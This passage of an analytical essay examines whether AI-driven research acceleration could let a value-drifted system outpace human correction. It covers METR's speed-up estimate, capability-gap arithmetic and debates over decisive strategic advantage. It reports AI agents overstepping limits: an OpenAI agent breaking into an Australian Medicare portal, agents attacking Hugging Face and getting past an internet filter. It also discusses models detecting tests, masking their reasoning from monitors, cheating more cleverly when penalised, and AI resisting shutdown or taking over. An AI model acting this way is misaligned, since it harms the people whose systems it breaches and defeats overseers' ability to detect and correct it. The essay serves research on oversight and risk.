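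METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this share was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. On a simple reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

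This evidence shows that AI now speeds up AI research, but we can't work out r from it. METR compared the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since, so its estimate doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. A loop with r above 1 would keep raising the pace, but a one-off gain from good research assistants could double it and leave it there. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and gave this as one reason its estimate might be too low. It said the estimate might also be too high, because the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

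METR looked for limits that would invalidate the feedback model and found no evidence that algorithms, chips or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits had changed several times as it learned more, so it was not confident. Employees said the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

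Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the decision in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already said that public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

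Anthropic had also been more definite about the speed-up in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold is less useful as a trigger for correction if developers can't tell whether they have crossed it until months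 later.

### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI speeds up research but doubts that this leads to an explosion. In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, which is the r = 1 case in the feedback model, where each doubling takes as long as the last. Naam expects AI to eventually do research autonomously, but he thinks diminishing returns would probably still prevent a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough.

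Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI, which published figures on how often its models complete real research tasks without help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Naam estimates that over the first seven months of 2026, the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, with July much like the rest of the period. Estimates based on benchmarks are much longer. METR had estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours, and extrapolating from Epoch's index gives about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about 16 times Naam's estimate.

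Naam admits that the two kinds of task are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is a good reason to doubt forecasts that rely on benchmarks alone. A system doing weeks of research must either be reliable at each step or be able to notice and repair its mistakes. If it completed each 15-minute step correctly 86% of the time and could not recover from an error, it would complete ten steps without an error only about 22% of the time.

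The OpenAI figures don't contradict METR's, since an assistant that needs frequent help can still double the speed of a research team. They matter more for forecasting, because if people have to keep setting direction and fixing errors, their share of the work will limit further acceleration. It is uncertain how quickly that share can shrink. Naam's figures end in July, when Anthropic had just finished training the first of the three recent unreleased models that METR examined, and the company's index rose from under 1% to 26% within six months. Both facts make it risky to assume that the loop will stay at its present strength, though neither shows that it is close to sustaining itself.

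### The revised forecasts

METR's report led several forecasters to expect faster progress. The largest changes came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, had expected a "superhuman AI researcher", able to do all parts of AI research, around 2030, but his median is now 2027. In the project's update, which Mowshowitz quotes, all its forecasters say that such a system will probably arrive that year unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work.

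If the first milestone arrives in 2027 and the second before 2028, as these forecasts suggest, less than a year will separate them. Mowshowitz's account of the update also bears directly on value drift, because it includes the prediction that the systems automated researchers build will become increasingly misaligned over successive development cycles.

The forecasters calculate that, if METR is right, AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had given only about a 4% chance to the kind of acceleration that then occurred. But the forecasters' update relies on METR's report more than on any other source, so it adds little independent evidence that the report is right. Errors in the estimate for Anthropic would carry over into the forecasts.

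Mowshowitz thinks that some people are overreacting, and that those who changed their minds most should have done so earlier, when the companies were describing a similar pace. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Informed people now defend a wide range of takeoff speeds:

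- Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Lifland worries that people may lose control of the future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months.
- Mowshowitz regards superintelligence in 2027 as a realistic possibility that plans should allow for, but not as the baseline. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's index, thinks that AI could plausibly do nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027.
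- Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly expects the current pace to lead to recursive self-improvement, as Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. OpenAI also says that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", in a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.
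- Naam expects progress that is extremely rapid by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden explosion soon.

Some of these views are about when a takeoff starts, and others are about how long it lasts. Someone could expect automated research in 2027 followed by gradual improvement, or a later start followed by faster improvement. METR forecasts neither the start nor the duration, but says there is a significant risk that further progress will bring even faster acceleration.

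Even Naam's view may not give people much time. Suppose research becomes twice as fast, so that the length of task AI can complete doubles every two months instead of every four. With no further acceleration, that length would grow a thousandfold in 20 months. This would be a hard takeoff by Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition, even without an intelligence explosion. Real research ability may not grow that fast, and there is no sign that it does in the OpenAI figures up to July.

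## How far ahead of its peers could one system get?

The argument's third premise is that one system pulls far ahead of all the others. A simple formula gives the size of that gap from the system's lead in time and the doubling time.

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every D months, and a follower takes the same path L months later. After t months, the leader is 2<sup>t/D</sup> times as capable as when it started. The follower is where the leader was L months ago, at 2<sup>(t − L)/D</sup>. Dividing the first by the second gives:

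capability ratio = 2<sup>L/D</sup>

The exponent is the lead counted in doublings, so a lead of one doubling always makes the leader twice as capable.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated a lead of this kind. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A four-month lead gives these ratios:

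| Doubling time | Lead in doublings | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| Four months | 1 | 2 |
| One month | 4 | 16 |
| One week | 17.4 | about 170,000 |

Capability has no accepted unit, so these figures do not predict power. If we measure capability by the length of task a model can complete, and that length doubles every four months, the leader in the second row can do tasks twice as long as its peers can. If we use the square root of the length instead, the same leader is only 1.41 times as capable. The table shows how strongly the gap depends on speed, whatever the unit.

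The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of hacking task AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. Closed models can therefore do hacking tasks about twice as long. But in the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers let it use five times as much text per problem. If open models benefit similarly, a follower with enough computing power could outdo a leader that has little.

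### A fixed lead when growth accelerates

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. In the feedback model of AI research, doublings get shorter if r, the number of capability doublings per doubling of cumulative research, is above 1. Suppose again that the leader's first doubling takes four months and that the follower repeats the leader's path exactly four months later. The ratio between them then changes as follows:

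| Months since the leader started | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 1.3 | 2 | 12 |
| 13 | 1.3 | 2 | 50 |

The follower is four months behind throughout. At r = 2, most of the capability gap opens in the last few weeks, so comparing the two systems at month 8 would give little warning of it.

The gap would also close again. Growth at r = 2 has to reach some limit before month 14, and the follower would reach the same limit four months after the leader. To stay ahead, the leader would have those four months to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one, such as control of the follower's computers.

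### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who keeps the gains

So far we have treated the lead as fixed, but real leads can grow or shrink. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself. It plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He thought the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart understood early on that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team pursued the idea for years. In 1968, they showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools don't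 seem to have made his team radically productive, even at improving them.

Hanson argued that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A project working in isolation has to do without them. He asked why a small team of AIs should succeed where UberTool would fail.

Yudkowsky's answer was mainly "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A computer mouse makes an engineer a little faster but leaves the engineer's mind unchanged, whereas an AI that improves AI changes the system doing the improving. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

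Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what lets the best competitor get far ahead of the others. The gap tends to be larger when competitors start with unequal resources, when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller when information leaks, when competitors share standards, or when they need inputs from one another. Hanson noted that farming and industry had produced much less lopsided results than the origin of life, where one form eliminated all the others, and he thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky pointed out that many projects can use the same good design, but an AI that seizes poorly defended computers can then defend them against other AIs.

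Hall's argument that an AI does better by specializing and trading than by improving alone also rests on the need for inputs. If the leader buys from others, some of its gains go to them. Even a leader that is better at everything can gain from trade, because doing one task leaves less time for others. But the leader can trade without selling its best methods. It can also copy itself, so it may need fewer specialist partners than a person or a company does. Its strongest reason to trade today is probably that it depends on other people's chips, electricity and money.

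Information about AI does leak, as Hanson expected, but resources are very unequal. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. It considers three ways for the poorer developers to keep up:

- They can invent better methods. But this also takes computing power, since ideas need testing, and the richer companies can pay more for talent.
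- They can copy the leaders' methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.
- They can train their models on the outputs of the leaders' models. This may make up for a several-fold difference in computing power, though probably not a tenfold one.

The last method works only while the leaders let others use their best models. Copying also takes time. A developer that learned a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it. In three months, capability would grow by less than one doubling if it doubled every four months, but by 13 doublings, or a factor of about 8,000, if it doubled every week. Faster AI might shorten training too, but it would have to shorten it for the followers as well as the leader.

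### How quickly rivals catch up today

The leading model changes often. On Epoch AI's benchmark index, GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, seventeen models led for a median of about seven weeks each, and none led for as long as 100 days.

A developer's lead can outlast its model's time at the top, because developers also overtake themselves. OpenAI's o1-mini lost first place after 96 days to another OpenAI model, o1. Some changes at the top are also too small to be statistically significant. Still, the two leading companies seem to have been close. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 when it came out 47 days later.

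Other developers are further behind:

| Followers | Time behind the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open models, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, general capability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open models, cyber capability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* |

The four-month figure depends on a generous test. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the gap is six months. Epoch also thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

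It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch's estimate for general capability has grown slightly since October 2025, when it was three months. For cyber capability, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say they think recent open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for, whereas nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025.

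All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A lead here means how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' present level. The two are equal if everyone follows the same path, but the second is longer if the followers improve more slowly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates both. By the first measure, Kimi K3, a Chinese model announced in July 2026, was about four to five months behind. By the second, on current trends, Chinese models would need about 11 months from April 2026 to reach the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, or about nine months if the fastest-improving Chinese developers keep up their pace.

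The longer figure is a better guide to how long a drifted system might have no equal, but it doesn't imply a larger capability ratio. Converting it to a ratio requires the followers' slower doubling time, and using the leader's would exaggerate the gap. The longer figure is less certain, since it relies on extrapolation and on a converted score for Mythos Preview.

The gap between companies' internal models may therefore be larger than the small gap between their released ones. The leading companies can also run more copies of the best models than their competitors can, and use them to speed up their own research. Epoch thinks this benefit may already be noticeable, and that it is not yet decisive but probably will be in the next few years. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

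### Decisive strategic advantage in a soft takeoff

How dangerous a few months' lead is depends on whether the leader can use it to overpower everyone else. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of advantages that would enable its holder to "achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). A hard takeoff could give an AI this advantage very quickly.

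Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slower takeoff could have the same result. He started from Christiano's view that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world as it was 30 years earlier, and that Germany in 1939, for example, could have defeated the world of 1910. The equivalent of a 30-year lead should then be three years if progress is 10 times faster, or about four months if it is 100 times faster.

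He thought a company could build such a lead by using public research while keeping its own discoveries secret. It would only have to keep more secrets than any rival, not innovate faster than everyone else combined. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, and noted that the Soviet Union needed four more years to build an atomic bomb even with spies inside the American project. He put the chance of one project or AI gaining a decisive advantage in this kind of takeoff at 30% or more.

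The historical comparison is shaky because Germany's army in 1939 depended on fuel, spare parts and trade that the world of 1910 could not have supplied. Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a field discovers 100 ideas a year, a project with 300 ideas that its rivals lack is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the project less than four months ahead.

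He compared two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars entering a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, most of its acceleration comes from something like a strong wind that pushes both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

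The lower rows of the first table assume that a four-month lead survives while the doubling time falls to a month or a week. If the lead instead shrinks in proportion to the doubling time, the ratio in the lead formula stays the same. A leader that relies mostly on public research therefore won't automatically pull away in a fast takeoff, but one that makes most of its own progress might.

Kokotajlo concluded that his main argument was wrong and that a widely distributed takeoff makes a decisive advantage unlikely. He still thought that a company with about 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain that advantage. A commenter suggested that the advantage might depend on the lead in ideas after all, and Kokotajlo accepted that this could be a better model.

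Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but thought this much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was mainly imagining that AIs would take over a company, which would then take over the US government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

### How intelligence becomes power

Kokotajlo's scenario depends on intelligence producing power over people and things. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that this often happens slowly. He separates intelligence from knowledge and from control, by which he means the actions a system is able and permitted to take. An AI could have excellent ideas for a new technology and still have to wait for experiments to show which ones work. For instance, physicists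 predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

In Luuk's model, a researcher picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction p of the ideas are useful, a test succeeds with probability β + (1 − β)p. Suppose a very intelligent researcher has β = 0.9 and an ordinary one has β = 0.1. If half the ideas are useful, the first is 1.7 times as fast as the second (0.95 against 0.55). If one idea in a hundred is useful, the first is 8.3 times as fast (0.901 against 0.109). However rare useful ideas are, this ratio can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

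Luuk calls the consequence a "fast-takeoff dilemma". Intelligence gives a large advantage only where most ideas fail, because elsewhere an ordinary researcher also succeeds quickly. In one pair of simulations, adding many useless ideas raised the intelligent researcher's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 times. This was because the ordinary researcher wasted more time, while the intelligent one hardly got any faster. Even a researcher that always chooses the best idea takes a long time if each idea needs a physical experiment. Such a researcher finished in 9.4 units of time when a test took one unit, and in 902 when a test took 100.

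This result follows partly from the model's assumption that its researcher can choose which idea to test but cannot invent a quicker test or replace an experiment with a calculation. The limit of 9 also depends on the values of β, and nobody knows how to measure β for a real AI. Luuk says that the simulation is not an empirical model of deployed systems and leaves out competitive races, so we can't use it to estimate how far one AI would pull ahead of another.

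The point about physical delays is still plausible, and it applies to manufacturing as well as research. A better design for a chip or a weapon is not much use until somebody builds it. But Luuk counts anything from minutes to a couple of weeks as fast, and months to years as slow. Some of his slow cases would still count as hard takeoffs by Sotala and Yampolskiy's definition, and a leader with months to spare could run many experiments.

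Luuk also accepts that physical delays don't protect purely digital systems, where an AI can test an attack in seconds and run many tests in parallel. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. A system that can break into computers could also gain money, secrets and more computing power. AISI values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. If the best closed model were the attacker, that gap would work against the defenders.

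Money and persuasion can also increase an AI's power faster than factories can. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's review suggested that an AI controlling more than half of the world's economic output could probably take over by military force alone. The participant regarded this share as an upper limit, since the AI might need far less if it could persuade the right people. Luuk answers that persuading one official is not enough if a critical action requires a physical key or separate approval from several people. In his digital simulation, adding steps that need authorization reduced the intelligent researcher's advantage from 8.6 to 2.8 times, because it spent little time on failed tests and so waiting made up more of its total time.

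Such approvals protect only the systems that have them. Luuk points out that companies have commercial reasons to remove steps that slow their AI down, and that approvals cannot help if an AI gets around them and acts before anyone responds. His examples of actions that could happen that quickly include automated bank transfers and changes to cloud computing systems.

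## Can people notice and stop a drifting system in time?

The argument's fourth premise is that people respond too slowly to stop a system whose values have drifted. To respond, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, trace it to a cause, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. Each step takes time, and halving the time for one helps little if another still takes months.

Some attacks leave people no time to notice, decide and act. The Slammer worm of 2003 at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to an analysis by David Moore and colleagues. Code Red, a worm from 2001, took about 37 minutes to double. Engineers had hours to react to Code Red, but Slammer had largely finished spreading within ten minutes, before most of them knew about it. But Microsoft had published a fix six months before Slammer appeared, and machines whose owners had already installed it were safe.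 A drifting AI would be harder to prepare for, because people can't fix a flaw they haven't found.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around the portal's blocks.

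The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the timeline. In Australian time, the four delays were roughly these:

| Delay | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent entered the portal on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
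| Attributing | OpenAI found the breach in its own records, so it knew which system was responsible | Close to none |
| Deciding | OpenAI investigated, then emailed the government on 10 September | 29 days |
| Acting | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, read the email after almost 36 hours and began to check it on 14 September; the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email | 9 days |

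Noticing the Medicare breach took the longest. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past runs, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Without that attack, the breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

The next 29 days of delay were largely OpenAI's choice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the Australian agencies a detailed account. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that this was a mistake and that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify those affected immediately. It is also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 and adding more monitoring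 during training. A company can adopt a new notification rule in a day, but building monitoring that detects a breach as it happens may take much longer.

The government lost time too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia told the country's signals intelligence agency on 15 September, but it didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny.

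These figures give some idea of how long people need to learn from a failure and fix its cause while the developer goes on training new models. They don't measure how long it would take to stop an agent in the middle of an attack, because OpenAI could have ended the run without telling anyone in Australia, and the run was presumably over long before the email. There is also no evidence that this agent's values had drifted or that it tried to hide. Kwon called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". A system that wanted to avoid discovery could have made each of these delays longer.

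Incidents at other developers took about as long to become public. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, in incidents dating back to April. In September, Google confirmed a breach that had happened in May. Both intervals end at disclosure, so the companies may have noticed the problems earlier.

Tracing an attack to its source can also take time when the victim is the first to notice. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody using powerful autonomous AI had hacked it, but it needed OpenAI to explain where the attack came from. Nearly a week later, OpenAI said the AI was its own, MyJoyOnline reports.

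### The cost of 84 days

News reports usually give the gap between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email as 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. One of those dates is in American time and the other in Australian time. In a single time zone, the gap is 83 days.

If capability doubles every four months, AI becomes about 1.6 times as capable during the 84 days people take to respond. If it doubles every week, AI goes through 12 doublings in that time and becomes about 4,000 times as capable. A response designed for the system that caused the problem might then be useless against the systems running by then.

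If capability doubles every week, people would have five days in total to notice the drift, identify its cause, decide what to do and act before capability grew by more than 0.7 of a doubling. A delay that seems trivial today, such as the 36 hours that OpenAI's email went unread, would take up almost a third of that time.

The same delay also allows more drift when the pace is faster. In the earlier example of a 1% loss per generation, with one generation per doubling, if a developer took 84 days to respond, the loss would be less than 1% at the slower pace but about 11% at the faster one. At the faster pace, the developer would also have to decide which of the 12 generations to go back to, and might not know when the problem began.

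### Carlsmith on early warnings

Carlsmith considered in 2021 whether people could correct AI systems that had started to seek power after deployment. He concluded that people "might well" succeed, but that success wasn't guaranteed.

He is hopeful partly because he expects "warning shots", in which systems that people can still control lie, escape from test environments or access resources without authorization. Weaker systems are easier to correct, and more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, because they are worse at predicting how people will respond. He would like these warnings to come early, when there is more time to understand them. Developers can also try to provoke such behaviour in a contained environment.

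One correction may then lead to others. After a serious failure, companies might recall products, and governments might pass laws or make international agreements. Carlsmith points out that people have held back from powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. A power-seeking AI would also face practical obstacles. It might need money, computers and human labour, and a large factory or laboratory would be hard to hide.

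However, he thinks warnings may become rarer as systems become more capable, even if their values are no better. A more capable system is better at working out what people want to see and which attempts to gain power they will detect. Its good behaviour could then persuade people that they had solved the earlier problem, or that the problem had only been a lack of intelligence. In a footnote, he considers the possibility that there is hardly any period of open misbehaviour, because the understanding a system needs to see the benefits of power may be much the same as what it needs to see the danger of getting caught.

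A system might also behave well for years and then stop when its circumstances change. In Carlsmith's example, other misaligned systems disrupt society so much that the first system has little reason left to cooperate. Its values would have been wrong throughout, but nobody would have seen a warning sign.

Even clear warnings may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments discussed it at a high level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet global warming is still getting worse. With AI, competition also puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, along with anyone who relies on their safer but weaker systems for defence.

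The events of 2026 fit the hopeful part of this account fairly well. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its records, and the search uncovered the Medicare breach. That discovery led to new monitoring and an Australian government task force. Information Age reports that the breach has also strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. But if AI capability doubles every four months, it would double three times in the year after the breach, so a law that took effect at the end of that year would apply to AI eight times as capable.

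We can't tell from the same events whether warnings will continue, because we only know about the failures that somebody found. If people find fewer next year, developers may have improved their models' values, or the models may have become better at avoiding detection. A count of incidents can't distinguish between the two, so people would need another way to find out what a system is trying to do.

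Some losses of control might not produce an incident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people losing influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any system having to attack anyone. People could try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Deciding to act would be harder than noticing the problem, since each step might look reasonable and each institution that might resist would be under pressure from the others.

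### Why noticing may get harder

Developers look for unwanted behaviour mainly by testing their models, but models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In his November 2026 Hinton Lectures on AI safety, Paul Christiano said that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

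A hypothetical example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could matter. Suppose a drifted model misbehaves in 10% of the situations that a test is meant to imitate. With 20 independent tests, developers have an 88% chance of seeing the problem at least once. Now suppose the model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. The chance falls to 18%, and developers would need about 200 tests to bring it back close to 88%. If the model recognised every test, running more tests would not reveal the problem.

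Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. This can reveal a bad plan before the model carries it out, but only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing and a monitor can follow it. Researchers have found that monitors can't always rely on the written reasoning. Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning may teach it to write more innocent-looking reasoning while doing the same thing.

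Christiano and Wiblin say that models already sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly instead of stopping. Carlsmith warned that penalizing models for lying could likewise lead them to lie more cleverly.

People may also have trouble understanding what a model has done. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review it. AI reviewers might miss the same things, or the systems under review might obscure their work.

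But more capable AI could make drift easier to notice. OpenAI's review required going through billions of past runs, which is more than any team of people could read, but software can search them all. AI may also help developers build tests that look more like ordinary use. Detection will get harder overall if models' ability to recognise tests and hide what they are doing improves faster than these tools, and nobody has measured both well enough to know whether it will.

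### What people have managed to stop

The two leading developers stopped some of their training in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies gave up time in a very competitive market, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a pause.

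OpenAI's next decision seems to have been quicker. On 20 September, an agent in one of its training runs got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. If this incident prompted the pause, the decision took at most five days. However, the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer, in which case the company took much longer.

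In each case, the developer had full control of the computers and the model did nothing to prevent the pause. Stopping a system is also different from repairing it. OpenAI paused, added safeguards and restarted, but within a month another agent had evaded a restriction.

People outside AI companies can sometimes stop an agent without a long investigation. In 2026, a software maintainer refused malicious code that an AI agent had submitted. A maintainer can reject bad code without first finding out who wrote it or why. This works when the person sees the harmful action before it takes effect and has the authority to block it.

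Automatic stops can be faster still. Software that ends a run whenever an agent contacts a forbidden address doesn't wait for a committee to meet, because people made the decision when they wrote the rule. But automatic stops also produce false alarms. If a company does a million runs a day and its monitor wrongly stops one in 10,000, staff will have 100 harmless runs to investigate every day. They may loosen the rule to save work, and then it will miss more real problems. A rule also covers only what the people who wrote it thought of, so a capable system may find another way to do the same harm without triggering it.

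### Why shutting it down may be hard

People who decide to stop a system may not be able to do so quickly. One common suggestion is to cut off its electricity. According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), US authorities could not do this both swiftly and lawfully. If the company responsible refused to act, the government would probably have to go to court before cutting the power. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware.

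The authorities would then have to find the right building, and cutting its grid connection might not be enough. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing the grid. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

All this would be difficult even if the AI did nothing to resist, and Christiano worries that it might. In his second lecture, he said that an AI trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. If a government then tried to shut it down, the AI could create confusion about what was happening. Gibbs reports that Christiano imagined a person on the street who cannot tell whether AI is causing the trouble or a government or technology company is abusing AI. The AI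 would then be deliberately lengthening the attribution and decision delays, which in the Medicare case came from office routines and caution.

People might also disagree about shutting AI down because they need it. According to BetaKit, Christiano says that individuals, companies and countries take a risk if they stop using AI while others continue. Each might therefore wait for the others to stop first.

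In *Paul Christiano*, an interview a few days after the lectures, Patel (2026) asked Christiano about his main worries. Christiano said that developers' risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice when things were "starting to go off the rails" and respond well. He also thought it would be risky to slow down in the middle of a rapid takeoff, because somebody might steal a powerful model while its developer was holding it back. The developer could switch off its own copy but not the thief's. Partly for this reason, he wants developers to slow down now, while they build the means to stop later.

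He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10% than 1%, and higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. But he said in his first lecture that such figures are personal opinion with no quantitative model behind them, as Christiano and Wiblin record. His opinion deserves attention because of his experience, which includes serving on the OpenAI Foundation's board and leading AI safety work for the US government.

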